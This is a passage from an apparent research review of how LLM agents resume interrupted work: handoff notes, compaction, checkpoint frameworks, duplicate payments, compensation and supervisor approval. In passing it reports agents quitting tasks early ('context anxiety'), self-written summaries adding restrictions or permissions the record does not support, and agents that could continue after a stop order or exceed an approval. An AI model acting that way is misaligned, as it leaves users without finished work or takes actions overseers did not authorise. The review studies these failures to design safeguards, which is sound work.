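Without faults, all four versions succeeded about 64% of the time. The guide helped more than the training, which fits Panthi and Abdelfattah's finding that agents benefit from a list of alternatives. But the guide also updated its statistics after each test task based on whether the benchmark marked the task a success, information a deployed agent may never receive. The training alone transferred poorly to other domains, adding 2.7 percentage points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general test of function calling.

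Chen and colleagues trained the agent on impossible tasks but didn't reward it for stopping, because such a reward could encourage it to give up too early. They also left these tasks out of the final test, so their results don't show whether it learned when to stop.

Hui and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-4B on successful runs that a language model had edited so that the agent diagnosed the cause of a change, checked the current situation before continuing and verified the final result. Its success rate on impossible tasks rose from 10% to 61%, and its overall score rose from 10.6% to 25.1%. Training on the unedited runs gave an overall score of 23.1%, but the agent made 32.7 tool calls per task, compared with 15.3 after training on the edited runs. Further reinforcement learning raised the overall score to 27.2%, still below Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, although the paper's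 abstract says the agent outperforms frontier models.

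## What does an agent need to know to pick up unfinished work?

An agent can still review what it has done when a tool fails. After a crash, a compaction or a handoff, the agent that continues the task may have little more than the files.

Suppose a coding agent is fixing a program that misreads dates. It changes one function, runs the tests, sees one fail and begins to change a second function. Then the process crashes. The agent that takes over finds two edited functions, but the files don't show which test failed, whether the second edit was a correction or a guess, or that the first agent had tried a third approach and dropped it. The new agent can work some of this out by rereading the code and running the tests again, but this repeats work the first agent had done.

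### Taking over with and without a record

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much work this rediscovery takes. They had Qwen3.6-27B start on 75 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and interrupted each run at up to three points: after the model's first edit to the source code, after the first test or other check that followed, and after its first edit following a failed check. This gave 181 interruption points.

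At each point they froze the files and gave them to a successor along with the original task. They varied only what else the successor received:

- nothing more
- the full record of the first agent's commands, edits and results
- a summary in ordinary prose
- a structured note with fixed fields, such as the files changed, the latest test result, what was still uncertain and what might need undoing

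A program used the log to fill in some fields of the structured note, and Qwen wrote the other fields and the summary. The table shows the results when Qwen was also the successor. An event is one action by the model or one result from a tool.

| What the successor received | Tasks solved | Median events | Median prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 | 1,630,000 |
| Files and full record | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
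| Files and summary | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| Files and structured note | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |

The extra context cut the median number of events by 20–59% and prompt tokens by 42–63% across Qwen and two other successors, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 24B. The reduction in events was about the same when the researchers repeated 40 of Qwen's takeovers three times each.

The first agent's traces had a median of 107 events, so a successor with only the files took nearly as many steps as the first agent. Inheriting half-finished code may therefore save little effort compared with restarting. The comparison is indirect because KC and Budathoki never had an agent restart, and their prompts advised every successor not to unless the existing changes were clearly wrong.

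The full record made the successor's first prompt about 12 times as long as the files-only prompt, but it halved the total number of tokens. The model rereads the whole conversation at each step, so taking fewer steps can outweigh a longer first prompt. The summary and the structured note reduced total tokens more than the full record did, but reduced steps less. These totals exclude the tokens Qwen used to write the summary and the note.

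The gains in solved tasks were smaller and less certain. The full record helped all three successors, by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points. The summary and the structured note clearly helped only Devstral, and their gains for Qwen and Gemma could have been due to chance.

Much of the summary's benefit to Devstral came from preventing it from breaking working code. In 61 of the 181 cases, the inherited code already passed the benchmark's tests. Devstral broke it in 14 of those cases when it had only the files, but in only one when it also had the summary. This difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra tasks it solved with a summary. The full record was more useful for unfinished work. Devstral completed 27 of 110 such tasks with the record, 18 with the summary and 15 with the files alone.

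### Why a failed test is expensive to lose

Takeovers required the most events when the first agent had seen a check fail and made one more edit. Given only the files, Qwen needed a median of 122 events when taking over at this point, compared with 101 after the first edit and 93 after the first check. Gemma and Devstral also needed the most events at this point.

KC and Budathoki attribute this to the evidence that had built up by then. After the first edit, the successor has missed very little. After the first check, it has missed a result, but the code hasn't changed since, so running the same check should reproduce it. Once the first agent edits the code again, the check shows only how the new version behaves. The failure that prompted the edit may have changed or disappeared, and the successor has to guess what the edit was for.

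Some of the extra cost probably comes from the tasks themselves. Only 31 of the 75 first attempts reached this point, and issues where a check has already failed are likely to be harder than average. Comparing successors at the same interruption points avoids that problem. In that comparison, the full record raised the number of tasks solved from 11 to 15 out of 31 for Qwen and from six to 12 for Devstral. But Gemma solved two fewer tasks with the summary than with the files alone.

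In the runs, the researchers found summaries that were accurate but omitted the exact test command the successor needed. They also found successors that trusted the first agent's diagnosis and pursued it unproductively, although the prompt told them to treat all handed-over text as history to verify. Full records contained so many failed attempts that successors spent effort separating them from useful evidence.

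No format was best in every case. In one case involving the documentation tool Sphinx, only the successor with the full record solved the task. In another, only the successor with the structured note solved it, because the note identified the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial fix. Each was a single run, so chance may have affected the results.

### When more history didn't help

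*ContinuityBench* applies a similar interruption to three existing benchmarks: tau-bench (simulated customer-service conversations), AppWorld (simulated everyday apps) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks). The agent first does each task without interruption. In the interrupted runs, it resumes from the live state of the half-finished task with no earlier context, a structured summary, or both the summary and the full history of actions. The models were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

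Interruption lowered average success from 41.7% to 28.0%. Agents given only the summary did better than agents given the summary and the full history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and interruption.

The framework's designers name three kinds of failure:

- **Conversational frame drift:** the agent loses its place in the conversation. A travel agent might greet the traveller again and ask for dates it already has.
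- **Recovery churn:** the agent stays busy recovering without getting any further, for example by checking the same booking over and over.
- **Over-steering:** the extra history pulls the agent too far in one direction. If the old record is mostly about a hotel search, the agent might go on searching after the traveller has picked a hotel.

The last of these would explain how a longer record could make an agent worse. But the summary won in 11 of 18 settings, which is weak evidence that a longer record usually makes an agent worse. If each setting were a fair coin toss between the two versions, the summary would win at least 11 times about 24% of the time. The settings also share tasks and models, so they provide less evidence than 18 independent trials would. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more history must be better.

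### Why might the two studies disagree?

In the coding study, successors with the full record solved the most tasks, whichever model took over. Out of 181 tasks, they solved two more than successors with the summary when the model was Qwen, nine more when it was Gemma, and ten more when it was Devstral. Several differences between the studies could explain why *ContinuityBench* found no such advantage.

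KC and Budathoki replaced the summary with the full record, whereas *ContinuityBench* added the full record to the summary. The record might help an agent that has nothing else but distract one that already has a good summary. Neither study tested the record both with and without the summary.

The tasks also differ in how long old information stays useful. The coding study froze the files, so a failed test or a rejected fix in the record still applied to the code the successor received. In a customer-service conversation, much of what people said early on may no longer apply. Similarly, in the experiments on changed requests, an old conversation lowered scores even when the agent had a perfect list of the current requirements.

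How well an agent picks up unfinished work may also depend on its model. *Recovery-Bench* starts agents from the environments and action histories left by failed attempts. GPT-5 did relatively poorly on terminal tasks from a clean start but much better in recovery, so a model's ordinary scores don't measure how well it handles another agent's mistakes in its context.

To settle the question, researchers would need to give the same models the same interrupted tasks with a summary, a full record, both or neither, and repeat each run several times. They could then swap the full record for an equally long one from an unrelated task. If the unrelated record did as much harm as the real one, length would be the problem. If it did less, the old agent's decisions and mistakes would be the more likely cause. Removing the dead ends from the real record would test that second explanation directly.

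### Having the history and knowing where things stand

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, October 2026) provides part of the missing comparison. The researchers gave six models the same half-finished work in different forms. One form was a transcript of the most recent steps. Another, of the same length, was a structured state in which GPT-4.1 had listed the relevant facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. On 739 of the tasks, each model also worked from the full history.

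These 739 tasks are synthetic and come in three kinds. In the first, a user settles most of a project brief and then changes the target region, and the successor must report the current brief. In the second, the first agent has already updated the address on an order, and the successor only has to write a report. In the third, the successor must describe the state of an unfinished coding job. The table shows how often each model met every requirement of a task.

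| Model taking over | Recent transcript | Structured state | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.0% | 47.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.7% | 47.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 30.7% | 42.9% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 42.2% |

Every model did best with the full history, which agrees with the coding study. But these tasks mostly test whether the successor can report details correctly, and a full history contains all the details. An agent that has to continue a conversation or operate an app can know every fact and still be misled by the history.

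GPT-5.4 passed 42.8% of tasks with a prose summary, slightly fewer than with the recent transcript. Some of the summaries had been cut off to fit the length limit, but structured state scored about three points higher out of 100 even against summaries that were not cut off and drew on the same information. In the coding study, prose and structured notes did about equally well. A likely reason is that a coding agent can check the files for whatever a summary omits, while the successors in many of the tasks given to GPT-5.4 had nothing else to consult.

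The advantage of structured state over the recent transcript depends on the scoring. When Li and colleagues added a requirement about reporting an order's status, structured state scored lower for five of the six models, although four of those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

In a further test, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the correct current state of each task, and it passed 85.3% of the tasks. It had passed 57.9% with the full history, which contained enough information to determine that state. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in working out the current state from a long series of events.

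Test results were again among the details most easily lost. In the unfinished coding jobs, the six models adequately reported earlier test observations in only 12.6% of cases when given the recent transcript and 38.9% when given the structured state.

In the remaining 300 tasks, the models had to find the code relevant to a software issue after another agent had taken ten steps towards solving it. Structured state helped all six models on these tasks. It named 93% of the relevant files the first agent had come across, while the recent transcript named only 12.6%. An agent's last few steps are a poor guide to its whole investigation because it may have found the important file early and then looked elsewhere.

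### Would the writer know what to put in a note?

Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, ran a small test of this. A simulated agent moved database tables one at a time, found that it had to use a particular setting, then started a long job and stopped. On resuming, it had to give the job's identifier, the number of tables it had moved, the next table and the setting. Each figure in the results table is the number of successes in 20 runs.

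| What the agent resumed from | 10 tables | 50 tables | 200 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| A note with contents of its own choosing | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| A note written from a list of the four facts | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The agent knew that the reader of its note would not see the conversation. Even so, in 17 of the 19 failures with 200 tables, the note was correct except that it left out how many tables the agent had moved. That number is easy to find in the conversation history, but a reader with only the note cannot recover it.

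This test used one small model on an artificial task, and the list gave the model the questions in advance. A real agent often can't know what its successor will need. Still, the test suggests one reason a summary can work as well as a full history in one study and worse in another, which is that the result depends on whether the writer happened to include the right facts.

With 200 tables, the agent could resume from a note using a prompt of about 640 tokens instead of 8,300. But when Hunt and colleagues included the tokens spent writing the note, the total was 10,978, compared with 9,401 for rereading the history. A note saves tokens overall if the agent resumes from it more than once.

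Compaction prompts list what an agent needs to continue unfinished work. The list in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, as quoted in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), covers progress and key decisions, constraints and user preferences, remaining steps, and critical data. *RECAP* (2026), which trains agents to work with compaction, uses a very similar prompt. It also keeps the original task and the agent's last action and result word for word, so the agent that resumes the work doesn't depend on the summary for them.

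Neither prompt explicitly mentions failed attempts or test results. A model might include them under progress or critical data, but the coding experiments suggest they should be listed separately. The structured note KC and Budathoki use has separate fields for observed failures and remaining uncertainty, and the plan file OpenAI recommends for long coding jobs has a section for surprises.

A summary can also include restrictions or permissions that the record doesn't support. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) found these in a small share of the summaries that two open models wrote for themselves.

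### How laboratories keep long tasks going

AI Engineer (2026) describes a November 2025 pattern from Anthropic for tasks too long for one context window. A first session turns a request such as "build a browser" into files that later sessions can read, including a list of features that marks which ones pass their tests, a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which stores the code's history. Each later session begins by finding its working directory and reading the progress file. The engineers kept the feature list in JSON because their models were less likely to overwrite it than a Markdown file.

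Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it neared its perceived context limit, a behavior they call context anxiety. Compaction didn't fix this, so they deliberately interrupted the agent, cleared its context completely and started a fresh agent with a structured handoff, which added delay and used more tokens. The behavior had largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, so they dropped the resets and relied on compaction. This account rests on the engineers' experience, without published success rates, but it shows that rules about handoffs can quickly go out of date.

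Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes what Claude Code keeps when it compacts its context. The model writes a summary that preserves design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and the agent continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently. The guide advises engineers writing their own compaction prompt to capture everything relevant first and trim afterwards, because the importance of a detail may become clear only later. It recommends compaction for tasks with a lot of back-and-forth and a notes file for work with clear milestones.

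A milder option than summarizing is to clear old tool results but keep a record that the agent called the tool, as Isabella He (2026) describes in *Context engineering*. By default, clearing starts at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results, while compaction starts at 150,000 tokens. Clearing is safest when the agent can fetch the same information again, as with a document that hasn't changed. Clearing test output is riskier, because rerunning the test after an edit won't show what the old code did.

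All these methods discard information before anyone knows whether the agent will need it. The separate event log in Anthropic's hosted service avoids this. The agent can work from a short context and fetch parts of the log, such as the events just before a particular action. In the date-reading example, the successor could start from a brief note and look up the failed test only when it couldn't explain the second edit. Neither the coding study nor the October benchmark tested a short note backed by a searchable record. An agent with such a record would still have to recognize that the note was missing something.

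## How can an agent resume without repeating or undoing finished work?

An agent can have a complete record of the earlier work and still take the wrong next step. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the user has confirmed invoice INV-42, and a second model takes over after the first has paid it but before the receipt is sent. The second model would pay the invoice again if it restarted the task, and would leave the receipt unsent if it assumed that the payment had completed the task.

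### What counts as a valid continuation?

Deng and colleagues set three conditions for continuing an unfinished task:

1. The agent can carry out the remaining steps from the state the task has reached.
2. Those steps preserve the choices the user has accepted and the effects that have already happened.
3. They complete everything the request still requires.

Sending the receipt, checking that it arrived and then reporting success meets all three conditions. The second condition applies even before any money moves. Once the user has confirmed INV-42, the agent can't switch to another invoice, but a successor that looked only at the account would see no reason not to switch.

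The full record contains all of this, and the coding experiments showed that such a record saves a successor a lot of work. But the successor still has to figure out which parts are settled.

### Listing what is owed before anyone plans

The successor's own plan is a poor place to look for omissions. A plan to check the payment status and then tell the user that everything is done contains no invalid step. The missing receipt shows up only when something else says that the agent owes one. Deng and colleagues therefore build a list of obligations before the second model proposes anything. Their system works as follows:

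1. A program records the choices the user has confirmed, the effects that receipts prove and the work still owed. For structured tasks, it finds the work owed by matching the request against the descriptions of the tools and removing whatever is already done. For conversations, a language model extracts it. The system then freezes the list, so the second model can't alter it.
2. The second model writes a plan for the whole remainder. Where possible, it rehearses on an isolated copy of the environment, so that no real email goes out. The copy may produce different identifiers from the live system, so the plan refers to "the identifier that the send step returns" and not to the one from the rehearsal.
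3. Before the first live change, a program checks the plan against the frozen list. The plan must use permitted tools, leave finished work alone, cover every obligation and include a way to get evidence for each claim of success.
4. The system runs the plan and compares each live receipt with the expected result. It accepts the task as complete only when live evidence supports every obligation.

If the program rejects a plan at the third step, the second model can try again with the same list. Once the system has made a live change, any failure ends the attempt. The system doesn't undo changes it has already made, so the next attempt needs a new list built from the new state.

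### How much did the list help?

Deng and colleagues tested the system on five benchmarks, including customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. A weaker model began each task and a stronger one took over when necessary. With GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, the system averaged 70.8% at 34.6% of the cost of GPT-5.5 alone, which averaged 69.6%. With GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, it averaged 70.8% at 22.0% of the cost of Sol alone, which averaged 70.0%.

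Much of that saving has nothing to do with careful resumption. The weaker model did the early work, and GPT-5.5 took over in only about 60% of the tasks. A second experiment isolates the handoff better, because GPT-5.5 took over from the same half-finished states each time, with more of the system switched on:

| How GPT-5.5 took over | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 58.9% | $68.82 |
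| With the frozen list, checking one action at a time | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| With the list and a plan for the whole remainder | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| With the full system, including checks on the plan and on live receipts | 70.8% | $38.80 |

GPT-5.4-mini scored 58.5% when it did the tasks alone, so bringing in GPT-5.5 directly added almost nothing. GPT-5.5 also scored about 11 points lower than when it started the tasks itself. The full system started from the same inherited states and made up the difference, so those states must have been recoverable. The final set of checks added 5.4 points, and about four-fifths of that gain came from the two customer-service benchmarks.

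The system preserves earlier choices without checking whether they were good, so its results depend on the first model. When Claude Haiku 4.5 began the tasks and Sol finished them, the average score was 5.0 points lower than when Sol worked alone, at 57.4% of the cost.

### When the list is incomplete

Deng and colleagues prove that if the checks are sound and the receipts are valid, any continuation the system accepts satisfies the frozen list. It satisfies the user's request only if the list is complete. Freezing the list stops the second model from dropping an obligation, but doesn't add any that were missing. For example, if the user mentioned early on that the accountant also needs a copy of the receipt, and the list omits this, a plan without the extra email can pass every check.

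In an audit, the list included 62 of the 68 lasting changes the tasks required. The six it missed were implied updates that didn't name what to change. Later checks blocked four of them, and in the other two cases the system reported success on unfinished work.

The checks caught many omissions by the second model. Of 43 rejected plans, 25 failed to cover an obligation, and only two were rejected unnecessarily. None of the 50 accepted plans in the audit made an unsupported change, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be almost 6%.

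### What runs again after a pause?

Most agents have no frozen list. They rely on a software framework that saves checkpoints and restarts the agent from the latest one. The restarted agent often does not continue from the line of code where it stopped.

LangGraph, a widely used framework from LangChain, divides a job into nodes, each a piece of code that may take several actions. LangChain's *Interrupts* explains that a node that pauses for a person's answer restarts from its beginning when it resumes. If the node created an expense record before asking for approval, it creates a second one on resuming. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate node, or to write them so that repeating them is harmless.

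A saved answer can also be matched to the wrong question. If a node includes several questions, LangGraph matches answers to them only by order. If the code skips a question when the node runs again, it could treat a "yes" to the hotel as a "yes" to the flight.

A developer using LangGraph can avoid repeating work by wrapping each action in a task. When the agent resumes, the framework reuses the saved results of finished tasks but reruns any task that started and didn't finish. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, a setting determines how much progress survives a crash. The safest option saves each checkpoint before the next step starts. The fastest saves only when the run finishes, fails or pauses, so a crash before then loses the intermediate progress.

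Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested whether frameworks follow their own documented rules for resuming. The main tests used short programs without a language model and counted each action in a separate ledger, so they measure the frameworks alone.

| Framework | Documented behaviour | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Reuses the saved results of completed work | Did so after a pause, but repeated completed work after a crash |
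| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Doesn't rerun completed work | Repeated a completed step |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Reruns the code before a wait | Did so |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Can resume an interrupted run | Couldn't restore a run that crashed inside a step |

The CrewAI result is the most worrying because the framework's own state didn't show that a step had run twice. In Khan's test, the first step finished, the second crashed, and restoring the checkpoint ran the first step again. CrewAI had rebuilt its state from the initial values, so its counter ended on the correct number, and only the external ledger showed the duplicate. If the first step had charged a card, an agent checking its saved state would have found one payment, while the bank would have recorded two.

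pydantic-graph had the opposite problem. It never repeated an action after a crash inside a step because it never got going again.

One approval can also trigger an action several times. In LangGraph, a second response that arrives after the approved action has finished does nothing. But if several processes respond while the action is still running, each can run it. Slow actions leave more time for this to happen. When 16 processes responded at once, the action ran 16 times in each of ten trials.

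Khan's results apply to particular versions, and LangGraph had already fixed two earlier faults of this kind. Still, *ACRFence* (2026) found reports of unwanted side effects from tool calls across 12 major frameworks, and none of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

### The gap between acting and recording

No framework can solve the whole problem by saving more often, because the agent can't update its checkpoint and a bank's ledger in a single step. If the agent makes a payment and then records it, a crash in between leaves the payment unrecorded. If it records the payment first, a crash can leave a record of a payment that was never made.

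*Nexus* (Nexilume Research, 2026) describes a platform for running agents across cloud servers and personal devices. The platform gives each operation an identifier that stays the same across crashes. It also keeps a journal of results from finished operations and reuses them after a crash. If it can't tell whether an operation took effect, it stops automatic retries. In tests where the worker process died, the journal reduced duplicate writes from six per task to zero and added an average of 0.93 seconds to normal runs. If a crash came after an operation took effect but before the platform recorded it, the receiving system also had to recognize the identifier and ignore the repeat.

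Some operations are idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. For example, setting a booking's status to "confirmed" twice leaves it confirmed, but adding a booking twice creates two bookings. An idempotency key, as in the timeout experiments by Liu, Liu and Lu, can make a payment idempotent too, if the service supports it. The agent should save the key before sending the request so that the key is still available after a crash. If the agent that resumes the work generates a new key, the service will treat its request as a new payment.

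If a request has no key, the agent should check its outcome with the service before retrying. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an approach in which the agent treats the outcome as unknown until the service provides evidence that the request succeeded or failed.

### Resuming a day-long run

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of resuming long runs. Its agents spend 12 to 24 hours trying to improve on published AI research methods, long enough to run into rate limits, network failures, machine crashes and exhausted budgets.

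Their own agent saves the full conversation after every turn. To resume, a program loads the conversation, removes any tool calls at the end that have no result, so they don't confuse the model, and adds a prompt to continue. Deleting these calls is reasonable for research in an isolated container, where repeating an unfinished command mostly wastes computing time. It would be dangerous for a payment, because the deleted call could be the only record that the agent tried to pay. Marking the call "outcome unknown" would be safer.

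Commercial agents needed other workarounds. Claude Code's resume function didn't work reliably during the experiments, so the researchers copied up to 140,000 characters of the old conversation into a new session. After repeated failures, Codex sometimes silently started a new conversation and lost everything the agent had learned. The researchers used a program that stopped Codex as soon as a new conversation identifier appeared after a failed turn, then reopened the old conversation.

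They also carried over the money already spent, including estimated costs from crashed runs. Otherwise an agent could exceed its budget by crashing often enough.

When many agents share a job, an interruption may leave finished and unfinished pieces mixed together. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a spending limit made 29 agent runs fail during work on the paper, 12 of them partway through. The first attempt to resume reran agents that had already finished, because the workflow tool could reuse results only up to the first changed call. If the third of ten agents had failed, for example, the tool would have rerun that agent and all seven after it, even those with good results. The orchestrating agent stopped that attempt within two minutes. It then read the logs and launched agents only for the unfinished items, telling each one to complete its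 predecessor's partial file.

A resumed agent should recover only part of its earlier state. The system in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) restores the conversation but rebuilds the instructions, rules and available tools, so the agent follows the current rules. If a manager lowers the spending limit while an agent is paused, restoring the old limit from a checkpoint would allow the agent to overspend. The system also finds interrupted subtasks by looking for runs that started but never ended, because a crash may have damaged the index that lists them.

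### Undoing work that can't be finished

Sometimes an agent can't finish a task, and leaving it half done is worse than reversing the completed steps. Database researchers faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. A long transaction could lock parts of a database for hours and delay other users. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of shorter ones. The system guarantees that either all of them complete or compensating transactions run to make up for the ones that completed.

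Cancelling a hotel booking is a compensating action. It offsets the booking without erasing it, and the traveller may still owe a fee.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. When an action fails, the system first retries it if the fault looks temporary, then asks the model for an alternative. If neither works, it goes through the log of completed actions and compensates for each one, starting with those that depend on others. For a conference trip, it would first cancel the airport transfer, then the flight the transfer was meant to meet.

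*Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that saga-style recovery assumes that each action has a compensating action that reverses it and that the system can reconstruct the original state, assumptions that fail when an action has an irreversible effect outside the system. An agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, but it can't undo the recipient having read the first one. The compensating action can also fail, and the agent then has to handle that failure too.

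Even when reversal is possible, the user may not want it. If the email service is down, a strict saga would refund INV-42 because the agent can't deliver the receipt. Most users would rather have the invoice paid and the receipt late. Deng and colleagues' system leaves the payment in place and reports that it couldn't finish. A saga is better suited to tasks whose parts are useless on their own, such as booking a trip, where a hotel room is no use if the traveller can no longer reach the city.

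Returning to a checkpoint is riskier than compensating, because it changes the agent's memory without changing the outside world. The agent may repeat a payment that is no longer in its memory, or reuse a single-use approval.

### Why a new plan needs the same record

The second model in Deng and colleagues' system replans, but it still relies on this bookkeeping. It writes its own plan for everything that still has to be done, working to a frozen list of choices, effects and obligations that includes none of the first model's remaining steps.

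An agent needs to know what has already happened whether it resumes or replans, but only resuming requires knowing where it was in the old plan. In Tewari's model, a replanner starts from the current state. If the record leaves out the payment of INV-42, the best plan based on that record begins by paying the invoice again.

Replanning can make a duplicate harder to catch. An agent that resumes and mistakenly repeats the payment step may send the same request with the same key, which the payment service can recognize. An agent that replans may pay by bank transfer instead. The bank has not received that request before, so its system has no way to identify the transfer as a repeat.

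The new plan must also be consistent with choices that left no trace in the outside world, such as the user's confirmation of INV-42 before the payment. RAC provides part of what the model needs to replan. After compensating, it tells the model what failed and what it reversed, so the new plan doesn't rely on a booking that no longer exists.

If the record shows that the agent sent a payment but not whether the payment arrived, the first step of the new plan should be to find out.

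## What does each policy mean for the people supervising the agent?

After an interruption, an agent can know exactly what it has done and still not have permission to continue. Its supervisor may have approved a plan, a spending limit or a single payment, and each way of handling the interruption raises different doubts about whether that approval still applies.

### New information, an obstacle or an order to stop

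An interruption can give the agent new information, block one of its steps or withdraw its permission to act. When the traveller corrects the destination from Lisbon to Porto, or the airline cancels the flight, the traveller still wants to reach the conference, so the agent should repair the plan or make a new one. If the traveller tells it to stop, it should do neither. An agent that treated the instruction to stop like a failed tool would look for another way to finish, even though the traveller told it not to.

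Tewari's model does not cover such an order, which takes the choice away from the agent however good the plan is. The agent needs permission even to undo finished work, because cancelling a hotel booking may cost the traveller a fee. While it waits, the agent can report what it has finished and which requests are still in transit.

The same keypress can mean any of these things. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by apparent reason. The user supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them and changed the requirements in 5%. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally.

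More than a third of the interruptions brought new information, but in at least 14% the user took the work back, and an agent that resumed after one of those would be competing with the user. An agent that can't tell which kind of interruption it has received should ask, because the user can answer in a moment and a payment made by mistake may be impossible to reverse.

### What has the supervisor approved?

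An agent that resumes carries out the plan its supervisor already approved, so the supervisor has nothing new to review. But the approval may have depended on circumstances that have since changed. Suppose a manager approved an expensive hotel because it was next to the conference centre, and the conference then moves across the city. Every remaining step still matches the approved plan, so an agent that checks only for a match won't ask the manager again.

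Replanning fits the new circumstances but may produce a plan nobody has seen. Tewari gives approval by human overseers as one reason to keep plans stable by penalizing each changed action. Repair leaves most of the approved plan in place, though the manager may not realize that the patch affects steps whose wording hasn't changed. Restarting follows the approved plan exactly but can still exceed the approval, for example by making a second payment when the manager agreed to only one. Abandoning returns the decision to the manager, which is the safest course when the agent's authority is in doubt, but an agent that did this after every small fault would leave the manager doing the agent's work.

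How much the reviewing work differs between repairing a plan and making a new one depends on what the manager checks. Suppose the approved plan has ten steps still to run when the hotel turns out to be full. A repair swaps in another hotel and leaves in place the three later steps that depend on it (the taxi, the calendar entry and the expense form). A new plan replaces six of the ten steps with six others.

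| What the manager reviews | After repair | After replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps dropped from the approved plan | 1 | 6 |
| Steps dropped and steps added | 2 | 12 |
| New steps, plus any kept steps that depend on them | 4 | 6 to 10 |
| The whole plan, with no changes marked | 10 | 10 |

The top two rows use measures that Talamadupula and colleagues associate with notifying other agents and explaining changes to a supervisor. By either measure, replanning creates six times as much work as repair. If the manager also checks the steps that depend on the changes, the ratio falls to between 1.5 and 2.5. If the agent presents the revised plan for approval, the manager must read ten steps under either policy, so repair saves no reviewing.

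### Does loyalty to an approved plan protect bad plans?

If small changes are easier to approve, an agent may keep patching a plan that was poor from the start. Approval is weak evidence that a plan was good. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using language-model agents as everyday assistants, found that some participants missed an itinerary that conflicted with the task, even when they helped carry it out. The study suggests that plausible plans can mislead people into trusting them.

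Showing the manager what has changed makes review quicker, but it also draws attention away from the unchanged part of the plan, where any original mistake would be. Asking the manager about the plan's assumptions might help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-generated plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, some participants identified assumptions behind the plan, some considered how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both and some did neither.

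The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. But participants found the what-if question more helpful, so reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to which prompt works. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that combining such prompts may be ineffective or even harmful. They tested first plans for writing tasks, so a manager reviewing a revised version of a familiar travel plan might behave differently. Still, a list of changes could easily include the failed assumption, such as "the conference is next to the hotel".

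A second safeguard is to have the agent ask for approval again when its changes pass a set size. With a limit of four steps dropped or added, the agent could swap the hotel without asking but would have to submit the new plan for approval. This saves the manager's attention for larger changes, which matters because people who have to approve action after action stop paying close attention, a problem Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

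Like plan distance, however, such a limit gives every change equal weight, even one that sends a payment to a different account. A rule based on size therefore needs a list of changes that always require approval, such as spending more, contacting someone new or doing something irreversible. It should also measure changes against the plan the manager last approved, so that small repairs count together toward the limit.

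Approvals can also expire. A time limit is useful when a task has been paused, because prices and permissions may have changed by the time the agent resumes. But the hotel approval could become obsolete within an hour or stay sound for a month. It would be more precise to attach conditions, so that the approval holds while the room costs less than £200 and the conference stays where it is. Very short time limits would bring back the constant requests that cause fatigue. Restoring an earlier state can also revive a one-time approval, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe to Resume?*

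These safeguards determine when the agent has to ask, and the objection is much weaker when the agent can ask. An agent can keep to the approved plan and still tell the manager that it has found a better one. Keeping to the approved plan preserves a bad one only if the agent says nothing or the manager has stopped reading its messages.

### How often do people step in?

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

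According to Anthropic, new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, because it expects them to create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

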